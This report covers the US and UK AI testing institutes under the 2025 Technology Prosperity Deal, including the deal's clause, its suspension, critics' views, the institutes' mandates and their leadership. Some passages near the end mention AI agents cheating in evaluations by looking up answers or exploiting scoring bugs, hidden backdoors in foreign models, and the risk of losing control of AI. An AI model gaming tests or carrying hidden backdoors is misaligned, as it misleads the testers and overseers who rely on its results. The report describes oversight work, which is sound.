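# The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute under the 2025 Technology Prosperity Deal

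## What the deal says about the two institutes

The Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum of understanding between the United States and the United Kingdom on artificial intelligence, civil nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology. President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed it on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country residence, during Trump's state visit. One of its many items concerns two public bodies that test AI models: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

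CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and works on technical standards for AI. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

AISI belongs to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it evaluates frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, and once had "Safety" in its name, a word it dropped in February 2025. The two governments both announced their institutes in November 2023. On 1 April 2024 they agreed a first memorandum on joint work, which the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises. The 2025 deal continued a partnership that was already well over a year old.

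### The clause, phrase by phrase

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, which contains the deal's full text, has four areas of cooperation: AI, nuclear energy, quantum technology, and a mixed group that includes research security and 6G telecommunications. The AI part has eight focus areas. The first is joint research programmes, and later ones include space, exports of chips and models, and workforce training. The last is a 55-word fragment about the institutes.

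The governments aim to advance the institutes' partnership "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The mission is to promote innovation, with "secure" describing the kind of innovation. This fits the opening paragraph of the AI list, where the governments propose to use their expertise in measurement and evaluation "to enable adoption and advance our collective security". On this view, a good test helps people trust and buy AI products as well as find dangers in them. The memorandum does not define "secure", which could mean protecting a model from theft, stopping criminals from misusing it, or national security in a broad sense. The word "safety" appears in the nuclear part but not in the AI part.

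One of the three activities the deal then lists is "working towards best practices in metrology and standards development for AI models". Metrology is the science of measurement, which for AI means making test results accurate, repeatable and comparable between testers. A standard here is an agreed specification of how to do something, such as run a test and report the result. The phrase "working towards" sets no end point, and best practices are not binding.

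The governments also want the institutes to improve their understanding of "the most advanced model capabilities". Capabilities are what a model can do, such as find a flaw in software or plan a chemical synthesis. The clause does not mention the separate matters of what a model tends to do without being asked and how well its safeguards hold up, but it does not exclude them, because the word "including" introduces the whole list.

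The last activity is "exchanging talent between the Institutes". Staff exchanges matter more here than they might elsewhere because much of what evaluators know is hard to write down, such as which prompts to try and when a failed run is due to a broken tool rather than a weak model. The clause doesn't specify how many people will be exchanged, how long they will stay or what they may see.

The clause on the institutes does not mention access to models, although the most advanced capabilities are often in models that developers have not yet released. It also does not provide for joint testing of models before release, and it sets no budget or deadline. Such documents are often vague, but the negotiators chose to be more specific in other parts of this one. In the nuclear part, the governments aim to complete reactor design reviews within two years and to be fully independent of Russian nuclear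 fuel by the end of 2028. In the quantum part, they plan a named benchmarking taskforce. The item on research programmes mentions joint funding opportunities and the allocation of computing power.

### What the 2024 agreement covered

The White House presented the clause as a change of direction. Its *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* puts the institutes first in the list of AI items and says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership, whereas the memorandum puts them last and uses the milder word "advancing". The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, a press release dated two days before the signing, describes deeper collaboration on "advancing the science of AI security" and on standards developed "alongside industry", with the safety of citizens among the goals.

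The word "refocuses" implies an earlier focus, and the natural baseline is the agreement of April 2024. The British government's summary of that agreement is fairly detailed. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, also published a one-sentence notice, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, which goes further on one important point.

| | 2024 agreement | Institutes clause, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
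| Aim | Shared objectives on AI safety | Promotion of secure AI innovation |
| Joint tests | At least one, on a publicly accessible model | No mention |
| Access to models | Sharing of access, in the AI Safety Institute notice only | No mention |
| Methods and standards | Shared evaluation methods, infrastructure and processes; work with other governments on international standards | Best practices in metrology and standards development |
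| Research | Joint technical research on AI safety | Better understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities |
| Information | Sharing across all activities, within national law and contracts | No mention |
| Staff | Institutes to "explore" exchanges | Exchange of talent |

The clause is firmer on staff and more explicit about measurement than the 2024 commitments, but it does not mention joint tests, access or information sharing. The significance of these omissions is easy to overstate, because the 2024 commitments were modest. The UK government summary specifies only one test, to be run on a model anyone could use, and the promise to share access appears in only one sentence of AISI's notice. Information sharing was also subject to "contracts", a proviso wide enough to cover confidentiality terms that a developer had agreed with only one of the institutes.

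The other reason is that the 2025 memorandum did not replace the earlier one. It states that nothing in it should alter existing agreements between the two governments. Joint testing and shared access, which the governments chose not to repeat in the 2025 text, therefore kept whatever standing they had before Chequers.

### Why measurement needs cooperation

Neither country can do the metrology work on the list alone, as a hypothetical example shows.

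Suppose two institutes give the same model the same task and each run it 100 times. One records 40 successes and the other 50. A model's output varies from run to run, so the count would wobble even if nothing differed between the two laboratories. The usual measure of that wobble is the standard error, which for the difference between two success rates is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) = 0.07,

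or 7 percentage points. A 95% interval runs about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) either side of the observed gap of 10 points, which gives a range from about −4 to +24. Zero lies inside it. The two institutes may have measured the same thing and had different luck.

Now let each institute run the model 1,000 times, with the same success rates. The standard error falls to 2.2 points and the interval narrows to about 6 to 14. Chance is no longer a good explanation. (The arithmetic assumes independent runs. A thousand runs made up of ten tasks, each tried a hundred times, can carry much less information about the model's general ability than the formula implies.)

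More runs establish that the gap is real but don't explain it. Suppose the institute with the higher score let the model execute code, told it in the prompt to check its work, and allowed an hour per attempt instead of ten minutes. Suppose also that the model's true success rate is 50% under those conditions and 40% under the other institute's. With 10,000 runs at each institute, the interval for the gap is roughly 8.6 to 11.4 percentage points. More runs would narrow it around 10 rather than zero, because the institutes have correctly measured two different things.

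If a government had set 45% as the threshold at which a model needs extra safeguards, the same model would fall below it in the country that recorded 40% and above it in the country that recorded 50%. Neither institute could detect the discrepancy alone, because it would get the same result each time it repeated its own test. They could look for the cause by swapping set-ups. If the institute that recorded 40% gets 50% with its partner's prompt, tools and time limit, the set-up explains the gap, and changing one item at a time will show which part matters. If the score stays at 40%, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in how the institutes mark an answer as correct or in which version of the model each received.

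All of this requires the institutes to share their prompts, software and scoring rules with each other. It does not require access to unreleased models, because the institutes can compare methods just as well on a public model. They could therefore carry out the metrology part of the clause even though the clause omits such access, but they would need that access to understand the most advanced capabilities before release.

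### Legal force

Almost every verb in the memorandum is some form of "intend". Under Section III, the text creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend anything. The two governments can modify it by mutual written decision, and either can end it by written notice. Termination takes effect on a date both agree or, failing that, 180 days after the notice. In January 2026, the British technology minister Kanishka Narayan told an MP who had asked about the deal's legal status that it was "a political and policy-level understanding" (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, published by the law firm Hogan Lovells in the week of the signing, similarly concluded that neither government had undertaken to change its laws or provide specific funding, and that the billions in data-centre investment American companies announced alongside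 the deal were not part of it.

Under Section IV, the governments intend to convene a ministerial-level working group within six months to set priorities and oversee joint projects. They also intend to hold formal discussions on progress within twelve months and every year after that. Both deadlines run from the date the memorandum "becomes operative", not the date of signing. Under Section III, it becomes operative "alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate arrangement.

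That arrangement concerns trade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations*, Trump and Starmer announced its general terms in May 2025 to deal with tariffs and related issues, a month after Trump had imposed new tariffs on most of the world. It covers cars, steel, beef, medicines, digital trade and "non-tariff barriers", which are rules such as food standards that can keep foreign goods out without taxing them. It is not legally binding either. On paper, the two institutes' plan to compare their measurements therefore depends on progress in trade. The memorandum does not define substantive progress or name anyone to judge it, so each government can decide for itself.

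### Suspension and present status

The United States used that freedom within three months. On 15 December 2025 British officials confirmed that Washington had suspended the deal the week before, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Business Recorder's *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports* (2025). The next day Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before cooperation could resume, according to AJ Bell's *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal*. The American statement cited Section III, according to the Xinhua report in China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025). By citing that section, the Americans relied on the trade condition instead of giving notice of discontinuation. The memorandum has a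 procedure for ending the deal but none for pausing it.

The reported American complaints were about British food standards, rules on industrial goods and digital regulation. None concerned AI testing. By then Britain had kept several of its trade promises, including a duty-free quota for American beef, and the United States had cut tariffs on British cars and aircraft parts. But in *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal*, a review for the trade association BritishAmerican Business, Lentini and Adam (2026) found little sign of movement on non-tariff barriers in either December or the following May.

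How much digital rules contributed to the pause is less clear. Two that may have contributed are the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, and the Online Safety Act, which regulates content on such platforms. Kate Joseph, a British trade official, told MPs in March 2026 that neither had been a major feature of the trade negotiations, but that people around Trump had raised the tax with other parts of the British government (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described efforts to settle both issues as stalled in October. These accounts can both be true if the argument over digital rules took place mostly outside the trade talks.

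The two sides resumed cooperation in stages, starting with the nuclear energy part of the deal in January 2026. In February the Financial Times reported that wider talks had restarted. Miller (2026), in *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume with focus on nuclear and fusion*, wrote that these talks focused on civil nuclear power and fusion.

At the March hearing the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked the trade minister Chris Bryant whether the deal was suspended. Bryant answered that work was "ongoing on chunks of it" and gave quantum research as an example. Byrne replied that the committee had heard the quantum benchmarking work had stalled, and Bryant then cited a fusion project. Bryant also said he had not seen the pause linked to American frustration over food and industrial rules, which is hard to reconcile with what Kratsios wrote in December. Kratsios is the better source on this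 point because he spoke for the government that imposed the pause.

Some of the confusion arises because "deal" can mean either private investment or the government-to-government programme, which is the part that involves CAISI and AISI. Joseph told the committee that much of the deal was about cooperation between companies, and that this cooperation was continuing. In June 2026 the business secretary, Peter Kyle, credited the deal with £300 billion of commercial activity, as Martuscelli reported in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (2026). Such statements can be true of private investment without being evidence about the government-to-government programme.

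The clearest official account of that programme is a letter Bryant sent to the committee on 8 May 2026. In the extract in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026), he confirmed the American pause and the nuclear reopening, and wrote that the ministerial working group would meet "when cooperation on the deal is resumed in full". Lentini and Adam likewise found that most strands of work were still on hold that month, and that only nuclear energy had seen limited re-engagement. On 4 July, Byrne (2026) still referred to "the suspension of the agreement" in *Build, don't beg*. In the latest assessment, from 27 October, Kirkwood wrote that the deal had "tentatively returned to the negotiating table" under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and that its revival "remains partial".

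Neither government appears to have announced a date on which the memorandum became operative. In October 2025, a month after the signing, Narayan still described the working group as due within six months of the memorandum "becoming operative", in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2025). His January 2026 reply on the deal's legal status did not settle the question. The American case for the pause was that Britain had not made enough progress on trade. If so, the condition in Section III remained unmet, and the deal most likely never formally took effect. There is some evidence that it did, since the December language of suspending or resuming the deal implies that it had begun, and officials had evidently started on some of the work.

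The working group had not met by 9 March 2026, when Joseph told MPs that it "has not happened yet" and that she knew of no timetable. Two months later, Bryant wrote that its first meeting would have to wait for full resumption. An MP asked again about the group's progress and membership later in May. The reply of 5 June, in the UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), mentioned continuing ministerial discussions but gave no date and named no members. The revival was still partial in late October, and there is no sign that the group has met since. The CBI, the employers' federation, had told its members in *UK US Tech Prosperity Deal* to expect a first meeting by April 2026, roughly six months after the signing. The governments have not technically missed a deadline, because the timetables for the working group and the yearly reviews both start from an operative date that nobody has set.

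The practical effect of the pause on the institutes is uncertain. Bryant's letter identified only one part of the deal, nuclear energy, as reopened, and his examples in March came from quantum research and fusion. But CAISI and AISI did not need the deal to work together. The published terms of their 2024 agreement do not link it to the trade talks, and the 2025 memorandum protects existing agreements, so suspending the memorandum did not by itself suspend the 2024 agreement.

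## What supporters and critics say about the partnership

Very few people have commented on the institutes clause itself. The two governments have restated it, and the trade association BritishAmerican Business assessed it as one of 27 commitments in the memorandum. Almost everyone else wrote about the whole deal, mainly its American investment, or about the two institutes and their work. Four views of the partnership emerge, mostly from people writing about these broader subjects.

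### Common tests as a help to business

The two governments and business groups see the partnership mainly as a way to get AI into use faster. Michael Kratsios described the whole deal that way in the White House announcement, saying that the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack", meaning the chips, data centres and models that customers need to run AI. British ministers talk about growth too, but Kanishka Narayan has also cited protection against AI risks as a reason for institutes to work together. Of AISI's pact with its Australian counterpart, he said that AI risks were moving fast, particularly in cyber security, and that "No country can tackle that alone", according to the UK government.

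*The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2025) is the fullest assessment of the clause from outside government. Lentini and Adam thought the clause formalised work the institutes were already doing, and that it mattered most to Britain because British firms could now contribute to global AI safety frameworks. The clause does not mention firms, so any such benefit would be indirect, for example through companies that advise AISI. They also expected common technical standards across the deal to reduce "regulatory friction", the difficulty of meeting different rules in different markets. In *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, mentions AI metrology as an area of cooperation and suggests that joint standards could make the American market easier to enter.

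Suppose a British company sells a fraud-detection model to a bank in Leeds and another in Chicago. The Leeds bank accepts a test report written to British practice. The Chicago bank does not know how the testers chose their cases or counted errors, so it asks for a second test. With an agreed procedure, both banks could rely on one report, and the company would avoid the second test. Jim Piazza of the IT services company Ensono argued more generally in ITPro's *'It’s a strikingly unequal partnership'* that vendors that can document their results on shared tests will find customers and funding more easily, and that adoption will speed up as more of them do so.

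The clause alone would not get the company that far, because it does not oblige any buyer or regulator to accept a result from the other country. Piazza himself said the standards still needed "teeth". Lentini and Adam complained that the memorandum lacked timelines and measurable targets for each commitment. They also reported that the governments had exchanged some implementation guides without publishing them. The CBI called the deal a vote of confidence in Britain but said businesses would want to see it delivered.

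### A working link between the two governments

Others value the partnership because it lets specialists in both governments compare what they know about dangerous capabilities, whoever is in office. The link began under President Joe Biden and a Conservative government in London and continued under Trump and Starmer. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI describes CAISI as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump", and argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

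The most detailed support comes from two developers that work with both institutes. On 12 September 2025, six days before the signing, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) argued that frontier development "must happen in close collaboration with allied governments", because outside experts spot problems the company's own staff might miss and continuing work achieves more than a single test before a release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, emphasised that governments have knowledge companies lack, because they employ people with deep experience of intelligence analysis and of how hostile groups plan attacks. Those people can judge which weaknesses in a model matter most. AISI says the work also gives governments a better understanding of the risks.

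These statements are better evidence that the institutes' work is useful than that the deal is. Both companies were describing voluntary arrangements that existed before the deal, and Anthropic refers to its "respective agreements" with CAISI and AISI, so either institute could in principle continue testing without the other. The companies also have a stake in voluntary testing, which gives them expert help with their products and leaves them free to withdraw.

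CAISI commented on the partnership a week after the signing, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The statement praises work that CAISI had completed with AISI, says the institutes "continue to work towards promoting secure AI innovation", and repeats the clause's aims on metrology, standards and advanced capabilities almost word for word. The word "continue" suggests that officials saw the clause as describing work they were already doing. The statement omits the exchange of staff, one of the few points on which the clause was firmer than the 2024 agreement.

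Britain may also be better placed than the United States to mediate technical disputes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI "highly effective" and think it could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower, the United States or China, created it. They note that other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Testers who use the same software can compare methods without waiting for talks between ministers.

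### Harms outside a security mandate

Critics who think the partnership leaves out wider harms to society worry mainly that two institutes focused on security and frontier capabilities could easily miss problems such as a recruitment model that rejects more women than men. Such a model does damage without any attacker, and it doesn't have to be especially advanced.

The clearest statements of this concern predate the deal and are about AISI's change of name in February 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, said the government risked leaving unaddressed "a whole range of harms to people and society" that it had promised to tackle through AISI, as Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was more concerned about AISI's partnership with a defence laboratory. It saw a turn towards military and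 national security uses of frontier models, which could make a country less safe because the models are themselves vulnerable to cyberattack.

In *The UK's £31bn tech deal with the US might sound great*, Davies (2025), who also works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, wrote that the deal seemed to be aimed at investment by American technology companies rather than at collaboration on goals such as AI safety. Davies did not discuss the clause on the two institutes, which provides for some collaboration of that kind. But the mission stated in the clause is to promote innovation, and Kratsios's remark about exports fits Davies's reading of the deal.

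Sarah Cameron, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said in the firm's *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* that the memorandum's wording did not reflect two sentiments in the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan says that innovation must come with effective assurance, meaning checks that a system works as claimed, and with protection for citizens, particularly marginalised people.

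Some critics would also object to the institutes' older safety agenda. A contributor to Tech Policy Press, writing about an earlier agreement between Britain and OpenAI, argued that sharing information about evolving capabilities would keep attention on "bogus debates about existential risk", meaning the risk that AI could destroy humanity. The writer wanted more attention to AI's effect on the climate and the harm done by automated decisions.

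When the British government announced the new name, it presented the change as a continuation of the institute's existing work. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called it the "logical next step", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security from the start, as Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025) reported. Hogarth's account suggests that the institute did not suddenly change direction, but it does not answer Birtwistle's complaint that no official body was responsible for some harms any longer. The announcement itself stated that AISI would not focus on bias.

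Cameron offered a better defence by pointing out that, since February, AISI had built an international coalition including Canada, Amazon and Anthropic to work on predictable systems, human oversight and the alignment of AI with human values. This work goes well beyond stopping hackers, though it would not necessarily catch the biased recruitment model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AI agents' attacks on governments and terrorists' attempts to turn language models into weapons make the decision to create AISI look shrewder. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. If those staff are scarce, there is a case for putting them on the gravest harms and leaving discrimination to another body, provided such a body exists and has the means to act.

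### Dependence on the United States

The most common criticism of the whole deal is that it makes Britain too reliant on American companies. In *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, Pia Hüsch and Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, asked how sovereign Britain's AI infrastructure could be if American companies paid for, built and ran it. They thought the celebrations had pushed aside difficult debates about tax, AI safety and data protection. Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* calls the deal a premature but reversible sacrifice of control over AI, and argues that Britain's strong research and talent gave it more bargaining power than it used.

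Adnan Masood of the technology company UST gave ITPro a commercial version of the argument: "The UK gets capacity; the U.S. gets the standard." Masood meant chips, cloud services and software tools, where customers who build on one supplier's products find it expensive to switch. The remark applies less well to the institutes, because Britain supplies testing methods as well as using them, as the American use of Inspect shows.

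Megan Kirkwood is concerned about what Washington can ask for in return, and doubts that the deal's benefits are clear enough to justify trading away Britain's power to regulate digital companies. Kirkwood sees signs that Andy Burnham's government may make concessions to avoid tariffs. In August 2026 the government indicated that it might reconsider the Digital Services Tax after the Trump administration said its threat of 100% tariffs was "not a bluff" (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood also cites a Politico report that Britain would replace the tax with an international solution once one was in place, rather than scrap it outright.

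Civil society groups wrote to Burnham the following month, asking the government to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies, in a letter published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). BritishAmerican Business had asked for nearly the opposite in 2025, when Lentini and Adam proposed reviewing the tax's long-term role as part of removing barriers to innovation and investment. Some British companies would therefore welcome a change that campaigners would call giving in to Washington.

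The Trade Justice Movement, a British campaign coalition, connected the argument to AI testing in its October 2026 report, *The Price of the Deal*. The report is about a UK–US digital trade agreement still under negotiation, not the 2025 memorandum. According to a summary published on 26 October by AFTINET, an Australian campaign group, the reasoning is that recent American trade agreements protect companies' source code and algorithms, and that a similar rule in a British agreement would make it harder for regulators to require safety tests, independent audits or information about how an AI system works.

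Such a rule would not affect the institutes' present work, because developers give AISI access voluntarily. It could matter if Parliament made testing compulsory and an American developer cited the rule to resist. The effect would depend on how the rule was worded. The source-code article in the US–Mexico–Canada trade agreement, for example, lets a regulator demand code for a specific investigation or inspection. A test that only puts questions to a running model may not need the code.

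Before the governments published the text, Nick Dearden of the campaign group Global Justice Now complained, "We don't know what we have given away", Common Dreams reported. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary at the time, said that the deal excluded Britain's digital tax, according to Just Security, and told the BBC that AI companies had received no guarantees on copyright, according to Pinsent Masons. The tax was still in force in October 2026. Kendall's assurances concerned only the contents of the deal, however. Because the memorandum depends on progress in trade, Washington can hold back cooperation over issues that the text does not mention.

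Another reply is that both countries gain. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in ITIF's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal Demonstrates Digital Solidarity, Says Center for Data Innovation* (2025) that AI leadership among allies is not zero-sum, because Britain gets infrastructure and the United States gets a strong research partner. Critics accept part of this argument. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning counted the new computing capacity as a success and did not see Chinese money as an alternative, and Davies did not want Britain to abandon collaboration with the United States. But according to Kirkwood, companies have since abandoned some of the investment pledges linked to the deal, which makes the case weaker than it was in 2025.

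### The two questions that divide them

Supporters and critics disagree about whether a security mandate still covers the main risks. Supporters can cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports that government testers found weaknesses, which the companies then fixed. Birtwistle's objection concerns risks that nobody is testing for, and finding and fixing more weaknesses of this kind would not address it. Resolving the disagreement would require knowing how broadly each institute interprets "security" and who deals with the harms that fall outside it.

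Supporters and critics also disagree about whether the cooperation is dependable when US and UK interests differ. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models before AISI tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). By 11 October it had reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Supporters who value the technical link can point to how quickly AISI regained access, after 17 days. Critics who worry about dependence can reply that a request from the White House was enough to interrupt it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri admire AISI's work but conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted.

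## Who leads the institutes and what their security focus covers

Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, less than four months apart, but their roles changed in different ways. The UK government told AISI which dangers to concentrate on, while the US government left most of CAISI's testing work in place and gave it a commercial and diplomatic purpose.

### The renamings

Peter Kyle announced the British change on 14 February 2025. The government wanted AISI to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It excluded bias and freedom of speech from AISI's focus. AISI gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence and national security bodies. Michael Birtwistle and the AI Now Institute objected to this announcement.

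The possibility that people might lose control of an AI system stayed on the institute's agenda under its new name, alongside dangers from human attackers. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves". He wrote that the government did not yet know the full extent of those risks but could not ignore them.

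The US AI Safety Institute nearly kept "safety" in its new name. On 27 May 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told an awards ceremony that people needed somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the press release kept largely the same responsibilities, including international engagement. On 3 June, Lutnick announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also complained in the announcement that censorship and regulation had been pursued in the name of national security.

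NIST (2025) wrote in a set of slides a week later that CAISI was now to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and research. SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, reproduced part of the Commerce Department's task list, which included security guidelines and voluntary agreements with developers. Other tasks had little to do with safety research, as CAISI was also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

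Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). A year later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming "more than cosmetic" and saw a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. Both descriptions fit, because CAISI still tests models for dangerous capabilities but now also has to advance American companies' interests abroad.

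In autumn 2026 CAISI took a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What "security" covers at each institute

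| Subject | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Priority | Priority; also looks for security flaws in AI systems |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Priority | Priority |
| Loss of control and alignment | Part of the mission | Not on the task list |
| Bias and speech | Outside its focus | Bias not listed; "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' systems is |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Several tasks, covering capability, adoption and hidden backdoors |
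| Standards | Advises policymakers and shares findings with allies | Voluntary standards at home, American dominance abroad |

The two institutes' security work is most similar on misuse. In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos, an Anthropic model, was substantially more capable in cyber offence than any model it had tested before. The British government then sent business leaders an open letter about the threat (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). CAISI's instructions are to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

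CAISI has also drafted guidance on how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI. NIST has opened the draft for public comment until 22 February 2027. If 30% of novices complete a laboratory procedure with only a search engine, and 45% of a similar group complete it with a model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The result depends on who counts as a novice, how long they get and what the comparison group may use. The deal's language on metrology calls for guidance on such choices.

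Both institutes have tested the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but for different purposes. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The AI Security Institute found that their cyber capabilities roughly matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag matters to defenders because a closed model's developer can watch for misuse and cut off users, which nobody can do once someone has downloaded a model. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models also cover security, since it must look for backdoors, but they serve its task of tracking international competition in AI as well.

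The institutes' written mandates differ most on alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. AISI lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" among the solutions it works on, and in October 2026 it published an alignment study of Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. Such studies examine what a model tends to do, whether or not anyone is trying to misuse it. CAISI's task list mentions "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems.

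CAISI's published work is broader than that. Its research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations by, for example, looking up the answer online or exploiting a bug in the scoring software instead of doing the task. Cheating makes the results unreliable, which is enough reason for a standards body to study it, but it also involves a model pursuing a goal in a way its testers did not want. Another CAISI document sets out practices for handling incidents while developers are still training and evaluating a system. CAISI therefore does some work on how models behave, mostly through measurement and incident response. These documents are weaker evidence of such work than a full alignment study of a leading American model would be.

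There is also some doubt about how much CAISI still publishes. On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Congress had begun asking in August why reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped appearing. CAISI has issued guidance since its latest renaming, as the uplift draft and the incident practices both carry its third name. But that guidance covers methods rather than the safety of particular systems, and the recent model assessments that NIST lists are of Chinese systems.

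AISI's directors now put loss of control near the centre of their advice. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned on 29 November 2026 that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

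The directors made cautious claims about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They saw evidence that AI was already speeding up developers' work, but said it was highly uncertain how far this would go. The Straits Times attributes to the letter the stronger remark that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", but the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that those words were Burnham's own interpretation. Even without them, the letter differs greatly from the 2025 renaming announcement, which was mostly about weapons, hackers and criminals.

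AISI interprets its mandate on speech more loosely than the renaming announcement implied. It ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in the journal *Science*. Persuasion is easy to justify as a security subject because a hostile state could use it, and CAISI is also concerned with foreign influence. Neither institute is responsible for looking for discrimination, which is harder to justify on security grounds.

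The clause's phrase "secure AI innovation" describes the two institutes' common ground on misuse, Chinese models and methods of measurement, but it fits the rest of their work less well. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI in March 2026. The first was the adoption of AI across the American economy, and the second was shaping "the international environment" to support the adoption of American AI. AISI has no equivalent duty to promote the adoption of British models. CAISI also has standing instructions to oppose some foreign regulation, so if Britain made the testing of American models compulsory, CAISI could end up arguing against AISI's new powers.

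### Who has led them

It is not clear who ran either institute day to day when the governments signed the deal in September 2025. Craig Burkhardt was acting director of NIST that June, and several NIST offices, including the one that coordinates standards, also had acting heads. Ian Hogarth had chaired the UK's AISI when it was renamed, and its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had helped set it up.

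Collin Burns, a researcher who had joined Anthropic in December 2024, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and left the post within days. The Associated Press wrote that the government had fired Burns. The Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This explanation for Burns's departure is plausible but rests on press reports, not a public government statement.

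Chris Fall took over about a week later. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years as a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026) but gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026).

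*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official later indicated everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. That may be true, and it would explain the short tenure, but not why the department had no successor ready. Officials said they expected to name one within weeks, but CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

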